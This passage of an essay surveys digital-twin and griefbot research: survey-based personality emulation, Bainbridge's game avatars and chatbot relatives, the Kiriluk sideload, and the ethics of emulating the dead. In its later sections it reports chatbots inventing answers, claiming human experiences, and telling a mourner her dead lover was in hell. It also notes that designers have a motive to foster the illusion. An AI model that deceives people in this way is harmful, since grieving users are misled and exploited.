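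A more general method brought a smaller gain. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, from November 2026, describes profiles in three parts: who the person is, how they make decisions, and what they value. In a test with 100 people, these profiles were more accurate than the raw survey by 1.27 percentage points on GPT-5.4-nano and 1.19 on GPT-5.4-mini. Most of the benefit came from the part on values. That fits Bainbridge's decision to record what people think is good as well as what they are like, but it doesn't test his double ratings. The values included budgets and attitudes to risk, and the gain came largely from predicting purchases. When each of the 17 tasks counted equally, the overall gain remained significant on only one model.

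Collecting more material of the same kind brings diminishing returns. Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 per cent of each interview, and accuracy on the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. For broad survey questions, about half an hour of talk gives an emulator most of its accuracy. Bainbridge's tens of thousands of items could still be useful, because Ahn and colleagues' analysis suggests that much of a person's individuality lies in views on particular matters, which a short general record is likely to miss. A long questionnaire could record many of those views directly, leaving fewer gaps for the software to fill.

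Fine-tuning can help or harm, depending on the examples. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions, and it reached 75.2 per cent, better than Opus 5.5 without such training. Fine-tuning made the two models that Ahn and colleagues examined worse at predicting individual views. One model's answers varied almost as widely as people's, but it often assigned the unusual answers to the wrong people.

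### Judges who know the person

All of these tests use short answers to fixed questions. In *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) argues that matching someone's questionnaire answers differs from convincing a judge who talks to the software over time, and that the result depends on the judge. He proposes scoring an emulation by how poorly judges distinguish it from the original person. If a judge identifies the real person 75 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, the judge's advantage is 2 × 0.75 − 1, or 0.5. The emulation's score is 1 minus that advantage, also 0.5. A score of 1 means the judge does no better than guessing.

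Brunet expects a good imitation of someone's style and disposition to satisfy strangers in a short conversation. Over longer periods, the emulation would also need the person's memories. To satisfy a spouse for years, it would have to change with events as the person would have. This is still a conjecture with a plan for experiments, but it identifies a weakness in Terasem's design. Psychologists who know someone only through a mindfile are closer to strangers than to a spouse, however long they study it. If Bamford and Danaher are right that survival depends on recognition by other people, family and friends would be more important judges than the psychologists.

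Long tests raise another problem, because the original person changes too. An emulation that still gave last year's answers could match the record but misrepresent the person as they are now. Brunet therefore suggests judging it by the range of responses the person might plausibly give, and the likelihood of each, without requiring it to follow the same path through life. Measuring that range requires observing a living person repeatedly. After the person dies, researchers can still hold back part of the existing record for a test, but they can't ask any new questions.

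## Emulating the dead: from game avatars to griefbots

Most of the relatives Bainbridge wanted to bring back had died before he wrote his questionnaires. For years he played them himself as characters in computer games. In 2025 he gave their writings to chatbots and used the chatbots to play his relatives.

### Playing a dead relative

Around 2006, Bainbridge made his first character for World of Warcraft, an online role-playing game, and modelled it on Aristotle. When he needed a priest for his research, he based one on his late uncle Max Rohn, an Episcopal missionary. In *Death and Transfiguration*, Bainbridge (2016) calls this kind of character an ancestor veneration avatar. It honours the relative, but he also wants the player to learn by taking on the relative's personality and thinking about the difficulties the relative faced.

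Bainbridge made 18 of these avatars for one study. *An Information Technology Surrogate for Religion* (Bainbridge, 2014) is a short manual for anyone who wants to do the same. For it, he played as eleven dead family members in various games. Each chapter describes a family member's life and then explores a game world that would have suited them.

In the last chapter, Bainbridge represents his sister Barbara Constance in Lord of the Rings Online with an avatar whose name, Anraeda, is an Anglo-Saxon word for something like constancy. He describes her playing the lute outside a tavern in an orchestra of ten, before an audience of about twenty. Barbara had acted in amateur theatre and loved that kind of music, so he thought this a fitting way to remember her. He wrote that with a fuller record of her, AI could have run her as one of the game's own characters, perhaps serving refreshments in the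 tavern. That character would have been close to a griefbot because software would have supplied her behaviour, whereas Bainbridge controls Anraeda himself, based on his memories of Barbara.

Bainbridge used another avatar to think about a turning point in his mother's life. As a young woman, Barbara Sims planned to become an anthropologist, but she left college and became a housewife, and he was never sure why. In the fantasy game Oblivion, her avatar worked her way into a university of magic and then dropped out, as his mother had. In a Star Wars game, her avatar finished her training and set off to explore the galaxy as an anthropologist. Her son made these decisions, so they aren't evidence of what Barbara Sims would have done. Any benefit comes from what the player comes to understand while making them.

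Bainbridge suggests that the avatars appeal to people because we carry partly independent mental models of those closest to us, and these models keep working after those people die. He calls the avatars the transhumanist equivalent of a religious ritual, though one that an atheist can also practise. An avatar in an online game depends on the company that runs the game. When Lord of the Rings Online closes, as several other virtual worlds already have, Anraeda will survive only in her brother's publications.

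### Bainbridge's chatbot relatives

In his 2025 article for Terasem, Bainbridge describes uploading his relatives' writings to ChatGPT-4 and telling it to answer as they would. The product he used turned each text into a set of questions and answers and then relied on that set in conversation, so anything missing from the set was likely to be missing from the emulation.

Bainbridge's great-grandmother Lucy had published an autobiography, and he uploaded its chapters about a two-year journey around the world. The emulated Lucy mentioned a broken lamp in Beirut but could not explain what had broken it or what happened afterwards. According to the uploaded text, her son and a playmate had sent a ball through the window and smashed a lamp that a lady had lent the family, and a neighbour found an identical one before the owner noticed. The software had failed to retrieve a memory that was in the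 record.

The same thing happened with his great-uncle Ernest Wheeler, who had dictated his recollections in 1954. The "Ernest" chatbot gave almost no information about the Dakota branch of the family, although the transcript described it. When Bainbridge asked specifically about a boyhood summer on the Dakota ranch, it described learning to ride and working as an assistant cook. A mourner who didn't already know about the ranch might never have asked about it.

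Turning a text into questions and answers can also distort the material it keeps. Bainbridge's grandmother June used to say that you can usually tell an actor at a wedding because he looks more like a guest than anyone else. The chatbot's stored answers instead say that actors blend in so well that they are virtually indistinguishable from the other guests, which loses the joke and nearly reverses the point.

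The "Doctor Bainbridge" chatbot is harder to interpret. Bainbridge's grandfather was a surgeon who argued in a 1930 article that slow passage of food through the gut could be the sole cause of mental illness in some patients, and that surgery could relieve it. Medicine has largely rejected the idea. When Bainbridge uploaded the article and asked about the causes of psychosis, the chatbot mentioned thyroid disease and infections but not the gut. He suggests that it may have left out the theory because other sources discredited it. If so, emulations of people from the past may drift towards present opinion and lose mistaken beliefs that those people held.

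But the theory may have been missing from the stored answers, as the lamp was. Another of his trials is evidence against drift. When he asked about the electric baths that Lucy's mother, Cleora Seaman, had used to treat patients, ChatGPT called her work groundbreaking, although Wikipedia says the treatment was practiced mostly by quacks. Asking "Doctor Bainbridge" directly about the gut would have helped to settle the question.

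For the last trial, Bainbridge used a ready-made online chatbot of J. R. R. Tolkien and wrote to it as his late uncle Angus McIntosh, a linguist who had known Tolkien. He asked about McIntosh's 1960 essay on a four-letter word in *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. "Tolkien" said he had come across the essay and that the word was "the f-word". The word was actually "know", which interested McIntosh because French divides its meanings between two verbs. The only online copy Bainbridge found was a set of page images that software couldn't search, so the chatbot probably guessed from the title. An invented answer like this is more dangerous to a mourner than Lucy's lapse of memory, which at least gives a reason to go back to the book.

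These faults come from the products Bainbridge used. A system that reads the whole autobiography for every answer would not miss the lamp in the same way. Better software would help less with another of his relatives, Lucy's husband, a clergyman whose long poem about weddings appeared in 1874. Speaking as him, the chatbot predicted that his marriage would grow stronger. The couple later separated and lived apart for the last two decades of his life, but the software could not have predicted that from the poem.

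### Emulating a family

Bainbridge's larger complaint is that simulations of the dead recreate individuals, whereas people live in families and groups and share much of what is in their minds. He wants to connect the records of people who knew one another, including how they saw each other and what they remembered of the same events. His example is a photograph of his aunt's 1939 wedding to McIntosh. He traced the people in it through obituaries, genealogies, grave records and a living cousin, but never learned how one bridesmaid knew the couple.

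Other people's records of a person can contain things that no self-record would. June's diary follows her son John from his birth to the poem he read at his Harvard graduation, and it includes early events he could not have reported himself, such as weeping in a shop lift at the age of one. Relatives' accounts might also correct a flattering self-portrait, as Bainbridge had hoped acquaintances' ratings would.

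Bainbridge expected that within a few years users would be able to bring several simulated dead people together to talk to each other. That could make the emulation livelier without making it more accurate. He caught "Tolkien's" mistake only because he had read the essay. Two chatbots with the same gap in their records could agree on an invented memory with nobody there to correct them.

Emulating a group also makes consent more complicated. Bainbridge acknowledges that his biography of Lucy revealed private facts that the people concerned would have wanted to keep secret. One was her husband's mental decline, which close relatives knew about. After he died, his son dissected his brain to look for a cause.

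### Who supplies the record and who consents

Consent is simplest when people make the record themselves. LifeNaut, Terasem's mindfile website, now includes expanded versions of Bainbridge's questionnaires. In his 2025 progress report, Ruben Novoa, vice president of the Terasem Movement Transreligion, estimates that twenty minutes a day for about five years produces a strong mindfile, which comes to some 600 hours. He advises people to decide what to leave out and to name someone they trust to manage the file after their death.

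With a griefbot, the mourner often supplies the data and shapes the result. *Can Chatbots Preserve Our Relationships with the Dead?* (Campbell, Liu and Nyholm, 2025) lists several companies that sell access to such chatbots, which it calls thanabots. One of them, YOV ("You, Only Virtual"), tells customers that "you never have to say goodbye". The product serves the mourner and the company, and the dead person may have had no say in it.

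Sparrow and Zhang ask whether the lack of consent matters, since nobody thinks they need permission to put a dead parent's photograph on the mantelpiece. One reply is that the parent presumably agreed to the photograph while alive, whereas emulations are usually made after the person's death. There is also the question of whether an emulation should be faithful to the person, flattering, or whatever best suits the descendants. Sparrow and Zhang leave open who should decide, and whether an executor's consent is enough.

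The sideload of Igor Kiriluk, which his friends made in early 2026, shows that these questions are hard even when no company is involved. Kiriluk died suddenly in 2022, at 47. His mother, who holds the rights to his data, gave permission and contributed her memories. The makers also claim his "counterfactual" permission, meaning they guess he would have agreed. The guess is reasonable, because he had been active in the transhumanist movement since 2003. But the sideload has talked to his mother as her son and published a list of his illnesses in the first person, and he could have supported the general idea without agreeing to either.

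The system is technically much more advanced than Bainbridge's trials. One LLM plans each reply, a second writes it using relevant parts of the mindfile, and the first then edits the draft. A separate store of facts, which the system updates after each conversation, overrides anything out of date in the mindfile. The builder added it because an earlier version kept promising to finish an article after people had pointed out that it was already published. The software also simulates his diabetes and his bipolar phases, and it places him in a virtual garden with a cat that his mother requested. It still forgets things, keeps returning to his unfinished doctorate and has to be corrected by hand every day.

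Kiriluk's closest friend found that the sideload conveyed his style, slang and interests very accurately. The friend is not an independent judge, since his own dream about such a sideload prompted the project. Other people reacted badly, mostly because of their religious beliefs or their views on consciousness. The sideload serves Kiriluk's mother and friends, but also its builder, who had wanted for some time to model a dead person and says that parents usually refuse. It also exchanges messages with a sideload of Leo Tolstoy, but Tolstoy and Kiriluk have no memories in common, so this still falls short of the emulated family that Bainbridge had in mind.

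### Whether the person survives

Kiriluk's mother treats the sideload as her son. Whether an emulation could be the person depends partly on what a person is. In *What Are Mindclones?*, Rothblatt argues that a person is a pattern of thinking, and that the same pattern can exist in a brain and in a computer. She calls a software replica that is functionally equivalent to someone's mind a mindclone. Critics object that a copy is not the original. She answers that people also differ from their younger selves yet remain the same person. She would count the mindclone and the original as one person with two sets of experiences, even if they lived apart for years.

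Readers of her essay were not persuaded. One imagined a mindclone in a perfect android body, standing next to the original, and a gunman who asks the original which of the two to shoot. The reader expected that anyone would tell him to shoot the copy, which suggests that people don't regard a copy's survival as their own. Rothblatt granted another critic that the original would feel pain the copy would not, but said this was no different from last year's self feeling pain that today's self doesn't. The comparison is limited, because last year's self and today's never exist at the same time, so nobody has to choose between them.

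Campbell and colleagues ask whether talking to a thanabot could continue a relationship with someone who has died. They argue first that a relationship can't pass to a different individual, however similar. Suppose a mother takes home one of her newborn twins, and after a week someone secretly swaps it for the other. She notices nothing, but her relationship with the second baby does not continue her relationship with the first. The same would hold for a thanabot that imitated the dead person perfectly but was a different individual.

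They then argue that a thanabot must be a different individual from the person it imitates. People often make the chatbot before the person dies, and one person can't be two. It would be arbitrary to say that the chatbot becomes the person at the moment of death, when nothing in the software has changed. A thanabot also has no physical continuity with the person's body or brain, and in their view it has no psychological continuity either, because LLMs reproduce statistical patterns in text and have no beliefs, memories or desires that are about anything.

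The coexistence argument won't persuade Rothblatt, who accepts that one person can exist in two places. The claim about LLMs is more controversial than Campbell and colleagues suggest, since philosophers still debate whether these systems have any mental states. But the two sides disagree less about present griefbots than about future ones. Rothblatt's claim covers only a full replica of a mind, and Novoa writes that the software needed to create one doesn't yet exist. So by Terasem's own account, today's griefbots do not continue anyone's life.

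Bamford and Danaher argue that identity depends partly on social recognition, which offers a way to avoid choosing between these positions. On their view, though, Kiriluk's case has no clear answer, because the people around him disagree.

Campbell and colleagues do allow thanabots a more modest role. Many psychologists and philosophers think that a bond with a dead person can continue after the death, and that people maintain it by visiting a grave, telling stories or keeping up a shared hobby. Talking to a thanabot could also help sustain this bond, which would still be with the dead person rather than the software. Bainbridge's avatars fit this account well, since nobody could mistake Anraeda for a sister who had come back.

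They also argue that, consequences aside, a relationship with a thanabot is worth less than a good relationship with a person. They imagine a friend called Jay, who seems kind and attentive but has no inner life, cannot leave, and makes up stories about his day. Most people would prefer a friend who actually cared about them. Campbell and colleagues concede that a thanabot might compare better with a bad relationship than with a good one.

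### What the name "digital twin" promises

The words people use for these systems may encourage them to believe in survival, whether or not it is real. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, trace "digital twin" to engineering, where it means a model of a physical object, such as a turbine, that is continually updated with data from the object. A griefbot can't meet that definition, because a dead person produces no new data.

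Annoni and colleagues try three looser meanings. A twin might produce the same kind of output as the person. It might also draw on the same memories and act consistently in every part of life. Or it might do all this and have similar experiences too. They conclude that present systems meet none of the three. Their main evidence on output is an experiment in which readers could usually distinguish the philosopher Daniel Dennett's own answers from those of a model trained on his writings. That model was a version of GPT-3, so the result is weak evidence of what current LLMs can do. The other two meanings are much harder to satisfy. Even a complete archive leaves out most of what a person thought and felt, and they consider it almost certain that LLMs have no experiences at all.

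They also object that people change while a trained model stays the same. This matters less once the person has died, although someone still has to choose which period of the person's life to emulate.

Annoni and colleagues worry that grieving people will take the word "twin" literally, trust the system too much, tell it too much, and put off accepting the loss. They see a similar danger in hospitals, where relatives might defer to a patient's "psychological twin" even when they know something about the patient's wishes that the software doesn't reflect. Voinea and colleagues dislike the term for the opposite reason. A twin is a separate individual, so they think the word understates how closely the software is meant to imitate one particular person, and they propose "AI Simulated Mind" instead. Annoni and colleagues reply that this name still oversells the software, and they prefer comparing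 it to an actor playing a role. They have no direct evidence that the label changes what mourners believe, and they call for studies of how users respond to different names.

### Effects on mourners

Campbell and colleagues think a thanabot might ease grief or loneliness for some people and give descendants a clearer picture of an ancestor. It might also cause distress. A woman using a service called Project December was upset when a chatbot based on her dead lover told her that he was "in hell", and later that he would haunt her. A mourner can also suffer a second loss if the company fails or the subscription becomes too expensive. In early 2025, Campbell and colleagues saw no robust body of research on thanabot users, and they expected the effects to vary widely from person to person.

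Sparrow and Zhang worry that an emulation may replace the mourner's own effort to remember. In Chinese ancestor worship, families make offerings before a tablet or portrait. For Confucians, much of the ritual's value lies in the attitude of the person performing it, and part of the ritual is the effort of keeping the ancestor in mind. Sparrow and Zhang reject the objection that any aid to memory is disrespectful, because it would also rule out photographs and shrines. But a photograph only prompts people to remember, whereas an emulation presents a finished character. It usually shows the person at one stage of life, and because it keeps talking, it may crowd out memories of other stages.

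Bainbridge's avatars avoid the first part of this criticism, since the player has to do the remembering, but they are more exposed to the second. A son who plays his mother as a Jedi may mix up the game with his memories of her.

Sparrow and Zhang also doubt that people would get much satisfaction from an emulation if they were fully aware that they were talking to a program, which gives designers a reason to encourage the illusion. When Campbell and colleagues tried YOV's chatbot, it sometimes called itself a virtual personality and sometimes said it had been watching Hitchcock films. Deception may not always be necessary, though. Kiriluk's sideload describes itself as an imperfect copy, and a few close friends still say they can feel his presence.

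The illusion would matter most where a company has something to sell. People may tell an emulation of their grandmother things they would never knowingly tell a business, because the real grandmother would have kept them private. Grief may also make them less able to notice when the company is using the conversation to sell them something. Sparrow and Zhang think this risk may call for regulation. The company that runs an online game also wants its players' money, but it doesn't control what an ancestor veneration avatar says to the family.
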